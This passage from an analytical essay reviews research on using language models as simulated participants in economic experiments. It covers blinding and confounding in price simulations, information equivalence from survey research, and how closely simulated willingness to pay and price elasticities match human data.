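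GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4 all failed to reproduce the human demand pattern with the plain prompt, but demand sloped down in all five with the introduction. GPT-4o's share of buyers fell from nearly 100% at the lowest prices to about 40% at the highest. A description of the design can therefore correct the slope without changing the model's role from subject to forecaster.

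In its written reasoning, GPT-4o no longer treated a price of zero as a possible error and accepted that the product was free. This suggests a simpler explanation than the removal of confounding, which is that the introduction lists 0% as one of the study's price levels, so the model has no reason to read a zero as a mistake. A researcher could test this by adding a sentence to the plain prompt saying that the price tag is correct. If that alone straightened the curve, the model would not need to know how the experiment was designed.

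Misreading a price of zero can't explain everything, since Gui and Toubia still got an inverted-U curve from GPT-4o mini after they removed the free products. But it may explain much of what went wrong in the newer models. Kong and colleagues summarise each model's result as a success or a failure, so their results don't distinguish a model that went wrong only at zero from one that went wrong at every low price. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to what produced its answer.

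Keeping the participant's role has a drawback. In Gui and Toubia's prompt, the forecaster knows the design but the customer, like the people in the human survey, does not. In Kong and colleagues' version, the simulated participant knows it too. Someone who has just read that researchers manipulated the price might refuse to pay double out of annoyance, or try to give the answer the researchers want. A model that imitated this person well would be simulating a different experiment from the one people took part in.

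### Two games in which the description was not enough

A description of the experiment's design specifies the model's situation but not how people decide in it. Kong and colleagues found that this omission matters in two games where players have to draw conclusions from one another's choices.

Kremer and Debo first ran the queueing game with people in 2016. Four players decide in turn whether to order a product that is equally likely to be worth $3.50 or nothing. Each player starts with $4 and pays $1 for every period of waiting, and every earlier order adds a period to the wait. In one condition nobody knows the product's value, and in the other each player has a 50% chance of knowing it.

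When some players are informed, an empty queue suggests the product is bad, because anyone who knew it was good would probably have ordered it. A long queue suggests the product is good for the same reason. Uninformed people therefore order less often at an empty queue when the game includes informed players, and a longer wait deters them less.

Under the plain prompt, GPT-4o compared average payoffs and inferred nothing from the queue. Ordering with a one-period wait leaves a player with $4 − $1 + $1.75 = $4.75 on average, more than the $4 from not ordering, while a two-period wait leaves only $3.75. GPT-4o therefore ordered only when the queue was empty, in both conditions. When the prompt described the design, GPT-4o ordered less often at an empty queue if other players were informed. But its stated reason was caution about being uninformed, and it still never ordered when the wait was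 longer.

The crowdfunding game comes from a 2025 study by Cason and colleagues. Inventors know whether their inventions are good, but investors do not. An invention receives funding only if two investors both contribute. An inventor may promise a bonus to any investor who turns out to be the only contributor. Inventors of bad inventions are more likely to have to pay this bonus, so offering it is cheaper for inventors of good ones, and investors can take the offer as a sign of quality. With human subjects, good inventions won funding more often when inventors chose whether to offer the bonus than when chance decided.

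GPT-4o produced the opposite result whether or not the prompt described the experiment's design. The simulated inventors rarely offered the bonus, which they treated mainly as a cost, and the simulated investors treated it as extra money instead of a clue about quality.

Other models did better, and the table shows which of them reproduced the human finding when the prompt described the design but gave no further guidance. Kong and colleagues report GPT-4o mini's results only for the shopping task.

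| Model | Shopping | Queueing | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Yes | – | – |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every model succeeded in both games once the prompt also explained how to reason. In the queueing game, the models had to start with a belief about what they could not see, then revise it based on the visible cue. In the crowdfunding game, they had to apply Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

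These instructions nearly tell the model the answer. Kong and colleagues suggest deriving them from the mechanism proposed in the original study, which is possible only when such a study exists. For a new experiment, they recommend starting from pilot studies with people or from the theory under investigation, then refining the instructions. A researcher who starts from the theory risks building the expected result into the simulation.

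An effect also counted as a success if it was statistically significant and in the right direction, whatever its size. In the queueing game, with both kinds of help, GPT-4o's drop in orders at an empty queue was little more than a third the size of the drop in the original human experiment, judging by the regression coefficients (−0.42 against −1.14). The other effect, that informed players make a long wait less off-putting, was nearly twice as large as in people (1.60 against 0.85).

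### Using the design or reciting the textbook

Telling a model that a study is about price also signals the result economists expect. Its answers could then produce a downward-sloping demand curve because it held everything else constant, or because it reproduced the curve shown in textbooks.

Kong and colleagues reject a similar explanation for the queueing game, arguing that if GPT-4o had memorised the published result, the plain prompt would have reproduced it too. This doesn't follow, because the model may recall the result only when the prompt describes the experiment.

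Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that naming an experiment can change the result. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, a person judges the lengths of lines after several others, who are secretly working with the experimenter, have all given the same wrong answer. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, never followed the group when the prompt presented this as a routine task. When the prompt named the experiment, the model followed the group in 83.3% of trials, compared with about 37% for people. In some of those trials, it identified the correct line but still gave the group's answer.

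Naming the experiment did not always produce the famous result. Two of Meta's Llama models stayed at or near zero. GPT-OSS-120B did not show the sunk cost effect (continuing a failing project because of the money already spent) under any prompt, although the effect is as well known as conformity.

A third effect, the framing effect, appeared almost only when the prompt named it. People show this effect when they prefer a safe option if the outcomes are presented as gains, but a gamble if the same outcomes are presented as losses. The effect was larger in an invented scenario than in the textbook one. Bose concludes that the model was not simply recalling the textbook figure and may have learned a general pattern for how such experiments turn out.

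Naming a famous experiment reveals more than saying that researchers varied a price. But the expected direction of the effect is at least as obvious in the shopping study, so a script of this kind could be enough to produce a downward slope.

Horton and colleagues are less worried by memorisation. They compare a game theory student who has memorised the solution to a particular game, and can't solve it when the payoffs change, with one who has memorised the definition of an equilibrium and can apply it to new games. A model that has learned the law of demand and applies it to yoghurt is like the second student, and if the law is right, applying it improves the simulation.

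Horton and colleagues also report a result that is hard to explain as recitation. When models had to value gambles, the more capable ones mostly gave the average payout. They departed from it most clearly, and in the way people typically do, when the persona was "very bad at math". The researchers searched the literature for a well-established link between poor math skills and such departures, and found none that the models could have copied, but they have no human data to show that the link is real.

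Their defence of memorisation works well for the direction of an effect. But a firm setting a price already knows the direction and needs to know how many customers it would lose. Textbooks don't give that number for specific products, such as a 32-ounce tub of Chobani yoghurt. Comparing the model's predictions with a single average demand curve applied to all 40 products would test whether the model adds any information about individual products.

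Neither study of unblinding tested a model released after 2025. The newest was GPT-4.1 in Gui and Toubia's comparison and GPT-5 in Kong and colleagues'. Lin and colleagues found user drift in more recent models, including Gemma-4-31B, but did not test whether describing the experiment's design reduces it.

An experiment could test whether current models use information about the design or recite the law of demand by changing only the explanation of where the price came from. With the same role and price range in both prompts, one would state that researchers drew the price at random, and the other that it was the shop's ordinary price. In the invented market of wealthy and ordinary areas, if the model used this information correctly, purchases would fall from 60% at $4 to 45% at $6 under the first prompt and stay at 54% under the second. If it were reciting the law of demand, it would give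 the same falling curve under both.

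## Is the experiment itself at fault, or only what is generalised from it?

Horton and colleagues accept that a model may fill in unstated facts differently across conditions, but they disagree with Gui and Toubia about the consequences. An experiment has *internal validity* if the difference between its conditions is the effect of the treatment on the subjects who took part. It has *external validity* if that effect also holds for other people and settings. Horton and colleagues argue that the filled-in facts threaten only external validity, as they do in experiments on people. Gui and Toubia argue that these facts confound the comparison itself, and Lin and colleagues call user drift a problem of internal validity.

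A researcher whose experiment is internally valid can report the effect and warn that it may differ elsewhere. Without internal validity, the reported number does not measure the price's effect on anyone, and collecting more answers won't help.

Horton and colleagues have a financial interest in the simulation company Expected Parrot, which gives them a stake in the answer, and Horton also advises Anthropic on economics. Gui and Toubia declare no competing interests. Readers can still check each step of Horton and colleagues' reply, because it relies on argument rather than private data.

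### Two applicants for a dishwashing job

The reply centres on the hiring simulation, which follows a field experiment that Horton published in 2025. That experiment randomly assigned a minimum wage to each employer in an online labour market, and applicants who had asked for less than the minimum had to ask for more. Employers hired almost as many people as before but shifted towards more productive workers.

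In the simulation, a model chooses between two applicants for a dishwashing job. One has a year's experience and asks for between $12 and $17 an hour. The other has no experience and always asks for $13. In the minimum-wage condition, any request below $15 becomes $15. The prompt shows only the resulting requests and never mentions a minimum wage. Horton and colleagues ran 24 versions of the question five times each on 43 models. Half the versions also gave $12 as the typical wage.

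The table shows how much the minimum wage raised the hired worker's hourly pay and experience. For comparison, I have added three imaginary employers who each hire the experienced applicant unless that person asks for too much more pay than the other.

| Employer | Effect on pay | Effect on experience |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: pays up to $4 more for experience | $1.00 | 0 |
| 43 models, no typical wage stated | $1.31 | 0.08 years |
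| Rule: pays up to $3 more | $1.67 | 0.17 years |
| 43 models, typical wage of $12 stated | $1.98 | 0.27 years |
| Rule: pays up to $2 more | $2.17 | 0.33 years |

Much of the effect on pay is automatic. The employer in the first row always hires the experienced applicant, but pay rises by $1.00 because the minimum wage raises the lowest requests. The effect on experience is more informative, because it appears only if the employer chooses differently. The simulation can't test whether employers hire fewer people, because the prompt requires them to fill the job.

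The simple rule fits the models' results well. On average, the models chose as if a year's experience was worth $3–4 an hour when the prompt gave no typical wage, and $2–3 when it did. Horton and colleagues use Gui and Toubia's critique to explain the difference, suggesting that without a stated wage, the models may infer one from the requests, which would make $17 look less excessive. Focalism is a rival explanation.

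### The reply, step by step

The argument of Horton and colleagues has five steps:

1. The researcher sets the wage requests, so they are unrelated to anything else that could affect the answer. Any systematic difference between the answers is an effect of the difference between the prompts.
2. If the prompt leaves out the typical wage, the model may infer it from the requests.
3. A human manager who read the same description would probably do so too.
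4. The experiment on managers would still be properly randomised. Its result might not apply where the typical wage is known, which is a question of external validity.
5. The same is therefore true of the simulation.

The experiment correctly measures the effect of the prompt's wording, but a firm wants to know the effect of the price. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes this gap. Changing one word, such as a patient's gender, is a precisely defined edit, but the resulting change in how the model interprets the prompt is not precisely defined. Statisticians call this problem *multiple versions of treatment*.

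The paper proposes checking whether an edit changes the output more than harmless rewording does. A larger effect would show that the model is reacting to more than a change in the text, but it would not rule out confounding, because a higher price, unlike harmless rewording, gives the model a reason to assume a wealthy neighbourhood.

### People fill in the blanks too

Strong evidence supports the third step. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, asked 3,080 Americans about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some respondents read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. All then said whether they would support using military force against it.

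They also answered ten questions about the country's background, including its wealth, religion and trade with the United States. The questions were about the country ten years earlier, to discourage respondents from treating the answers as consequences of its system of government. When the description contained few other details, the two groups differed on all ten questions. For example, respondents who read that the country was a democracy were more likely to think that it was mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States.

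Dafoe and colleagues explain this by assuming that people know roughly which features go together in the real world and update their beliefs accordingly. The factors that confound studies of real democracies should then also confound a survey about an imaginary one. Gui and Toubia's account of language models is very similar. Researchers studying people had also paid the problem little attention. Dafoe and colleagues found any awareness of it in only 14% of the comparable survey experiments they reviewed.

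Two versions of a survey are *information equivalent* if they differ only in what respondents believe about the factor under study. If *Z* is the version and *B* is a respondent's beliefs about everything else in the scenario, this means that

*B*(*Z* = 1) = *B*(*Z* = 0) for every respondent.

Randomising *Z* is enough to measure the effect of the wording on the answers. To measure the effect of believing that the country is a democracy, the researcher also needs the wording to affect the answers only through that belief, a condition called an *exclusion restriction*. Dafoe and colleagues warn that if information equivalence fails, the measured effect need not be related to the one the researcher wants.

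This weakens the fourth step of the reply. If a researcher reports an effect of democracy that partly comes from beliefs about religion, the researcher is wrong even about the people who took the survey. Horton and colleagues are right that human experiments share the problem, but that doesn't make it a problem of external validity.

*Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) provides a clearer case of an effect that fails to generalise. It compared three national survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same topics. Giving people information in a survey increased their knowledge and changed their attitudes, but the real announcements had a discernible effect only among people exposed to the information. The survey results could be correct for the people who took part and still poorly predict the effect of an announcement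 that many people never hear about.

A lack of information equivalence doesn't always overturn a result. Dafoe and colleagues found less support for attacking a democracy in every version of their survey, including one that greatly reduced the differences in background beliefs.

### Who the shopper is, what is on the shelf, and what the shopper thinks

The comparison with human subjects works better for some unstated variables than for others.

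Fixed facts about a person include age, income and past purchases. Reading about an imaginary country changed what Dafoe and colleagues' respondents believed about it, but not their own age or income. Similarly, a manager who guesses the typical wage from two job applications is still the same person. In a simulation, however, the person's own traits can change with the treatment, as Lin and colleagues found. This is like picking a price and then recruiting the kind of people likely to encounter it.

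For these variables, Gui and Toubia, and Lin and colleagues, are right, because randomisation balances only the traits that subjects have before the treatment. A persona can help balance those traits too. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) simulated two experiments on attitudes to climate change. They built each persona from a real respondent's pre-treatment answers and had it answer under both conditions in separate sessions. This keeps the recorded traits the same across conditions, though the model can still vary traits that the answers don't cover.

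**Facts about the setting** include the rival's price, the expiry date and the typical wage. Horton and colleagues have a better case here, because people who read a short description also have to guess these facts. But this applies only to experiments that use descriptions. In a real shop, the rival's product is on the next shelf with its own price. Horton and colleagues note that a field experiment takes place in the setting of interest, so all this information is specified by definition. Their simulation is modelled on a field experiment, but its prompt leaves this information ambiguous.

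They compare it instead with an imagined version in which managers read the same short description. Those managers would probably infer a typical wage too, but perhaps one that varies less. Dafoe and colleagues expect a treatment to affect background beliefs more when respondents know less about the real case. Someone who has hired dishwashers for years knows what they earn, so two high requests should not change that estimate much.

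**Beliefs that a real shopper would also form** belong in the estimate. A shopper who sees an expensive carton of juice may conclude that it is better juice, which is one way price affects demand. A simulation that prevented this inference would be less accurate, and Horton and colleagues are right to regard filling in such details as useful.

The model's inference still has to resemble a human one. A model can infer too little as well as too much. GPT-4o inferred too little in Kong and colleagues' crowdfunding game, where it missed the signal of quality.

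Facts and beliefs are hard to separate in a simulation. A real shopper might suspect that cheap juice is about to expire, then look at the carton and find that it isn't. The price affects the shopper's suspicion but not the expiry date. A simulated shopper has no carton to check, so nothing in the simulation can correct the model if it assumes that the juice is old.

### Which effect does the researcher want?

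Whether an unstated variable should change with the price depends on the question. Dafoe and colleagues decide this by asking whether the treatment would affect that variable in real life. If not, the variable should be the same in both conditions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a product's price rises by $1. The higher cost alone lowers the share of shoppers who buy it by 20 percentage points. Shoppers also take the higher price as a sign of quality, which adds 3 points. If rival products also become more expensive, the share rises by 10 points, and if the shoppers are wealthier, it rises by another 5. A blinded simulation that includes all four effects gives a total effect of −2 points. The table shows the correct answers to four questions a firm might ask.

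| Question | What changes besides the cost | Correct effect |
|---|---|---|
| What if we raise our price today for shoppers who already know how good the product is? | Nothing | −20 |
| What if we raise our price today for ordinary shoppers? | Beliefs about quality | −17 |
| What if we raise our price permanently and rivals raise theirs? | Beliefs about quality, rivals' prices | −7 |
| How do sales differ between cheaper and more expensive shops? | Beliefs about quality, rivals' prices, the shoppers | −2 |

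Horton and colleagues could say that −2 is a valid effect of the prompt and that it generalises only to the fourth question. Gui and Toubia would call it a biased answer to one of the others. Both descriptions fit the number, but a firm planning to raise its price today is asking the second question, and it could lose a lot of money by relying on an answer to the fourth.

The same reasoning helps to choose between the two results of the hiring simulation. In the field experiment, each minimum wage applied to only one employer, so the typical wage in the market should have stayed about the same. The simulation that states a typical wage is closer to this, which favours the estimate of 0.27 years over 0.08, provided that focalism did not cause the difference. But under a national minimum wage of $15, the typical wage for dishwashers could not remain $12, so a prompt that kept it there would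 leave out part of the law's effect.

Horton and colleagues recommend the usual remedies for doubts about external validity, such as theory, further experiments and robustness checks. Their second run was a good check because it stated a wage, a specific variable that had been left out. Rewording the prompt more generally is less useful. If ten versions all leave out the typical wage, the model can infer it from the requests in all ten, and the results will agree but share the same bias.

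Even a simulation that handled all these variables correctly would depend on an assumption that an experiment on people does not need. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) concludes that tests comparing two versions of something, such as a web page, are correct "by design" with people but "only by assumption" with language models. A randomised test on people measures an effect on people, but a simulated test does so only if the model's answers are linked to people's answers in the right way. The paper adds that the assumptions are hardest to justify where simulations would be most useful.

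### Remedies from research on people

Dafoe and colleagues tested three ways to make survey versions information equivalent. One was to tell respondents that the situation was general and not about a specific country in the news. This made little difference.

Another approach was to state more facts, as Gui and Toubia did with their personas. Details about the country's military strength, alliances and trade reduced the differences in beliefs about those and closely related subjects, but large differences remained in beliefs about its region, wealth, religion, race and oil.

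Adding a fact to the description can make the confounding worse. If the description places the country in the Middle East, a reader may infer more about its religion from whether it is a democracy, because democracy and religion are more closely linked there than in the world as a whole. Long descriptions also become implausible. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a Western European democracy that uses Sharia law in criminal cases, though no such country exists.

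The most effective remedy was an *embedded natural experiment*, a story in which something close to chance decides the treatment. An army officer shoots at the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president dies and the military takes power, and in the other the president lives and the country remains a democracy. Whether the shot kills the president has little to do with the country's religion or oil reserves, and for most of the ten background questions the differences between the groups were much smaller than with the other remedies.

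The story has its own drawbacks. It applies only to countries where one death could bring down a democracy, and respondents may sympathise with a president who has survived a shooting. To check for sympathy, Dafoe and colleagues wrote a reversed version in which a dictator's death leads to democracy, and the estimated effect was similar.

In another experiment, respondents imagined working for a firm that allocated free childcare places by lottery, and read that they had either won or lost. The two groups still had somewhat different beliefs about the firm. The description had not given the odds, so winners may have assumed that the firm offered many places and losers that it offered few.

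This suggests a prompt that none of these studies has tested. The model would still play an ordinary customer, but in a shop where a computer draws each day's juice price at random from a stated range. The childcare result shows why the range matters, since without it a high price could still suggest an expensive shop.

However, a customer who knows that a computer picked the price has no reason to take it as a sign of quality. In the invented example, the correct answer to this prompt would be −20, while the firm wants −17. Gui and Toubia's unblinded prompt avoids this problem, because only the forecaster knows about the random draw.

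## How close do simulated effects and price elasticities come to human ones?

Even if a prompt holds every unstated variable constant, the simulation can still produce a wrong estimate, because the model may overstate or understate how strongly people respond. Only a comparison with human results can reveal this kind of error.

Early comparisons gave mixed results. In 2024, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to predict the effects in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects but were too large. The digital twins in *Twin-2K-500* reproduced about half of the effects in 11 behavioural experiments. Gao and colleagues, writing in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, tested models on a game in which two players each ask for a sum from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other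 also wins a bonus of 20. The pattern of the models' requests was quite different from people's.

In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) gave models from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3 the instructions for nine laboratory experiments on business decisions, which independent teams had recently repeated with people. In one, participants ran an imaginary shop and ordered more stock when they financed it themselves than when their customers did. The models often reproduced the direction and statistical significance of such effects, but the spread of their answers frequently differed from the human spread, even in strong models. Changing the temperature and other sampling settings brought the two closer.

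### Why can a high correlation hide the wrong effect sizes?

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, however steep the line is. Suppose three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points among people, and by 3, 6 and 12 points in a simulation. The correlation is 1, the highest possible, even though every simulated effect is three times as large as the human one.

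Pooling different experiments can also produce a high correlation. Suppose one experiment compares two messages on one topic, with effects of 1 and 2 points, and another compares two messages on a different topic, with effects of 11 and 12. If a simulation gives 2 and 1 for the first pair and 12 and 11 for the second, its correlation with the human effects is 0.98, yet it ranks the messages in the wrong order in both experiments. The correlation is high because the simulation correctly predicts which topic is easier to change people's minds about, but that doesn't help someone choose between two messages on the same topic.

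In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) found that simulated respondents produced a good ranking but some badly wrong values. They built a simulated respondent from the answers of each of 1,271 people in a 2025 survey of the Baltimore area, then had GPT-4.1 answer 22 questions that were new in the 2026 survey. They registered the predictions before the new survey began, so the model could not have memorised the results.

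The simulation ranked the questions by their average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71 between its ranking and the real one, compared with about 0.2 for two simple statistical methods. The typical error in a question's average was only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the simulation predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past 24 hours, when 37.5% had. It also predicted that residents walked a few times a week, when they walked a few times a month.

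The simulated residents' answers also varied too little, which can inflate effects in another way. Researchers often report a *standardised effect*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers. In the Baltimore study, the average variance was 0.06 for the simulated answers and 0.10 for the human ones. If a treatment moved the simulated and human averages by the same amount, the standardised effect would be about 1.3 times as large in the simulation, because √(0.10 ÷ 0.06) ≈ 1.3.

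Since simulated effects tend to be too large, some researchers propose using them only to rank treatments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cautions that such a ranking is less precise than it looks. A simulation can always put ten messages in order, even if it can distinguish only the best few from the worst few.

### Forecasts of new experiments

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested models on results released after their training data ended. The models used researchers' preregistered plans to forecast 3,068 standardised effects from 39 papers. The forecasts were substantially more accurate than predicting no effect every time or predicting the average effect in other papers.

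This is good evidence that models can predict something about the size of effects as well as their direction. But the models forecast results from a full description of the design, like the expert in Gui and Toubia's unblinded prompt, rather than playing the participants. A registered plan also usually reveals which result the researchers expect.

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) reports a less successful test on a single behavioural trial. It fine-tuned models on related trials and surveys, along with a small pilot sample from the trial itself, but the models did not reproduce how the interventions changed people's behaviour.

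A model can imitate behaviour quite accurately and still miss an effect. Suppose 40% of people exercise regularly without a reminder and 43% do with one. A model that predicts 41.5% for both groups is off by only 1.5 points in each, but it estimates an effect of zero. Fine-tuning rewards the model mainly for getting close to 40%, because most of what people do is the same in both conditions.

The two results may be compatible. A forecaster who knows which kinds of policy tend to have large effects can do well across 39 papers, but that knowledge is much less useful within one trial, where the interventions may be very similar.

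How useful a model is for prediction also depends on the outcome. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) measures this by the number of human observations a model can replace. The model was worth about 600 observations for predicting whether Americans own their homes and about 20 for predicting their hourly wages.

### Differences between groups of people

A population average can be roughly right even when the figures for particular groups are wrong. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models against a survey of American attitudes and a survey of values in 63 countries. The models predicted each person's answers from their demographic details. Chen and colleagues also made predictions with simple statistical methods, such as looking up the most common answer among people with the same details.

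No model beat the best of these simple methods. On the values survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. They also greatly overstated how much demographics explain. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of it in the simulations.

Chen and colleagues then used the simulated answers to choose which group to target, a common marketing decision. The simulated gaps between groups were two to four times too large, and the models chose the wrong group in 50–72% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model tested, exaggerated group differences at least as much as a small model with 8 billion parameters.

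The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, reached a similar conclusion about digital twins in September 2026. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reported that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion article, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), adds that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to give some answers almost unanimously.

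Neither study included a treatment, so a simulation with these faults could still estimate the average effect of a price correctly. But a firm often wants to know which customers a price rise would drive away, and for that it needs the differences between groups.

### What would people pay for fluoride?

A study of simulated demand is most informative when it has a human benchmark, the researchers set the prices, and the prompt states the rival product's price. *Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2025) compared simulated and human choices of toothpaste, laptops and tablets. *Can Generative AI Replace Market Research?* (Nelson, 2024) compared models' price estimates with a survey the Harris Poll had run for a client. *What Makes a Sale?* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations between sellers and buyers. The table also includes two simulations from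 earlier sections, one of diapers and one of H&M trousers.

| Study | Benchmark | Who set the prices | Rival's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and colleagues | Human survey choices | Researchers, who varied them by design | Stated |
| Nelson | Human survey answers | Researchers in the survey; models estimated prices directly | Not reported |
| *From Model Choice to Model Belief* | The model's own choices | Researchers | Stated, always 30 cents |
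| Choi and colleagues | Economic principles | Researchers, at five levels | None given in the main text |
| *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* | Human purchases | H&M, in ordinary trading | Absent from the example prompt |

Brand and colleagues come closest to meeting all three conditions. They used *conjoint analysis*, in which people choose between products that differ in several features, including price, and a statistical model works out how much each feature matters. The result is a *willingness to pay*, the extra amount that a feature is worth to the average customer:

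willingness to pay = effect of the feature on appeal ÷ effect of a $1 price cut on appeal.

In a pilot with an early OpenAI model, fluoride raised a toothpaste's appeal by 1.647 units and a $1 price cut raised it by 0.484. The simulated customers would therefore pay 1.647 ÷ 0.484 = $3.40 for fluoride. An earlier survey of 401 people by Fong and colleagues gave a figure of $3.27, and its estimates matched real market outcomes. For deodorant without aluminium, the simulated figure was $0.91, less than half the human figure of $1.97.

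The close match on fluoride was fragile. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave $4.42 in the same study, and $4.95 when the prompt no longer stated the customer's income. Brand and colleagues infer that the model's default customer is wealthier, so income is another unstated variable that the model had filled in. When they added flavours and more combinations of brands, the figure rose to $8.20, compared with $2.60 and $2.90 in their own surveys of people. Every prompt stated both products' prices, so an unstated rival price can't explain the change.

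The results for laptops were also mixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo's values for storage and memory were 64–90% of the human values, but its values for the MacBook brand and a larger screen were negative, while the human values were positive.

Fine-tuning on human answers helped with new features of a familiar product. The original model's answers implied positive values for two unusual toothpaste flavours, cucumber and pancake, that people disliked. After fine-tuning on a survey about ordinary flavours, both values became negative, though the value for pancake was −$2.40, compared with about −$7.00 for people. The original model's answers also valued a laptop's built-in projector at about $1,074, roughly three times as much as people did. Fine-tuning on a survey about ordinary laptops removed most of that error, as did switching to the newer GPT-4o without fine-tuning, which gave a value of about $333.

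The benefit of fine-tuning did not extend to a new kind of product. Tablets share several features with laptops, but fine-tuning on laptops made the model's values for a tablet's brand, storage and memory less accurate.

Fine-tuning also failed to reproduce differences between customers. Men in the human survey would have paid $50 less for a MacBook than for a Microsoft laptop, and women $249 more. A model fine-tuned with each customer's income and gender predicted $45 more for men and $57 more for women. Before fine-tuning, the model had exaggerated the differences between income groups. Human respondents earning under $50,000 valued a gigabyte of memory at $17.80 and those earning over $150,000 at $19.40, while the simulated values were −$4.40 and $99.60. For the simulated high earners, a higher price also made a laptop more attractive, so the $99.60 is not a willingness to pay in the ordinary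 sense.

In October 2025, Brand and colleagues described the simulated estimates as realistic and comparable to human ones. In their April 2026 revision, they describe the estimates as sometimes comparable, but often inaccurate and in some cases of the wrong sign. They now recommend using models to supplement human studies rather than replace them. They expect the most reliable gains from fine-tuning when a firm already has survey data on the same kind of product and the same population.

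Asking models directly for estimates worked badly in 2024. Nelson had six models estimate the best price for a premium product sold at warehouse clubs such as Costco. In 81% of cases, their estimate exceeded the one from a survey of 523 people, often by more than 25%. Nelson suspects that the models relied on online prices, which are often higher than those at warehouse clubs. Some models also predicted that a 10% price rise would reduce sales by 10%, apparently repeating a number from the prompt.

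### From willingness to pay to elasticity

A simulation can get willingness to pay right and the price elasticity wrong. Willingness to pay is a ratio, so if the simulated customers respond twice as strongly as people to both fluoride and price, the two errors cancel out. They don't cancel in the elasticity. In the choice model that Brand and colleagues used, known as a *logit* model,

price elasticity = price coefficient × price × (1 − product's share of choices),

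where the price coefficient is the change in appeal for each extra dollar. For a $2 toothpaste chosen half the time, the pilot's coefficient gives −0.484 × 2 × 0.5 = −0.48. If both coefficients were twice as large and the share stayed the same, fluoride would still be worth $3.40, but the elasticity would be −0.97.

The temperature setting can cause this kind of error. If the model's whole answer is one word, sampling at temperature *T* divides every coefficient by *T*. Two researchers who use the same model and prompts, one at a temperature of 0.5 and the other at 1, would then get the same estimate of what fluoride is worth, but the first would find customers twice as responsive to price at any given share.

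The diaper simulation shows how much this could matter. GPT-4o chose between Pampers, at 25 to 40 cents each, and Huggies, at 30 cents. The price coefficient was −0.463 for each extra cent, and Pampers had about half the market at 34 cents. The elasticity at that price is −0.463 × 34 × 0.5 = −7.9, so a 1% price rise would cut Pampers' sales by nearly 8%. If the answers had been single words, a temperature of 2 would have given an elasticity of about −3.9 and a temperature of 0.5 about −15.7, though demand would still have sloped down at both settings.

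The study has no human data to show which of these figures, if any, is right. It aims to measure a model's answers more efficiently, so its benchmark is the average of GPT-4o's own choices. When the researchers read the model's probabilities directly, they needed 16 runs per price to estimate the coefficient to within 5%, compared with 383 when they counted choices. A firm could use this method to learn precisely how GPT-4o responds to the price of Pampers without learning how parents respond.

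Focalism may have made the simulated demand too steep. Almost every simulated customer chose Pampers when it cost less than Huggies, an abrupt shift like the one in Gui and Toubia's Coca-Cola test. The diaper prompt described both brands because, without descriptions, the model tended to choose on price alone.

### Two directions, both profitable

Choi and colleagues built RetailSim, a simulation in which one language model delivers a sales pitch and another asks questions before deciding whether to buy. They ran it with eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and changed the prices of eight fashion products by up to 10%. The share of buyers fell with every price increase, and they conclude that the simulation reproduces the normal relationship between price and demand. The table's revenue column assumes a normal price of $10.

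| Price | Share who buy | Revenue per 100 customers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | 64.8% | $583 |
| 5% lower | 61.7% | $586 |
| Normal | 57.7% | $577 |
| 5% higher | 57.3% | $602 |
| 10% higher | 56.6% | $623 |

A 10% price cut raises the number of buyers by 12.3%, an elasticity of about −1.2. A 10% price rise lowers the number of buyers by only 1.9%, an elasticity of about −0.2. According to this simulation, the shop could increase its revenue by moving the price in either direction. Some of the difference between the two elasticities may be sampling noise. If the difference is real, it is the opposite of what loss aversion would predict, since people who dislike losses more than they like equal gains should react more strongly to the price rise.

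Choi and colleagues also compared buyers given price-sensitive personas with buyers given price-indifferent ones. The average elasticities were 2.58 and 0.76 in absolute value. The difference is in the right direction, since price-sensitive people should respond more to prices, but that principle can't be used to check its size. The price-sensitive persona is also an instruction to give price a lot of weight, so the gap partly measures how well the model follows instructions. Given how much Chen and colleagues' models exaggerated group differences, the gap could easily be too large.

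These two figures are also hard to reconcile with the table, where the elasticity between the lowest and highest prices is only about 0.7, because an overall elasticity would normally fall between those of the two groups. The likely reason is that Choi and colleagues calculated an elasticity for each product before averaging, which gives a rarely bought product as much weight as a popular one. Losing a few buyers can then have a large effect on the average, since a product whose buyers drop from two in 100 to one has lost half its sales.

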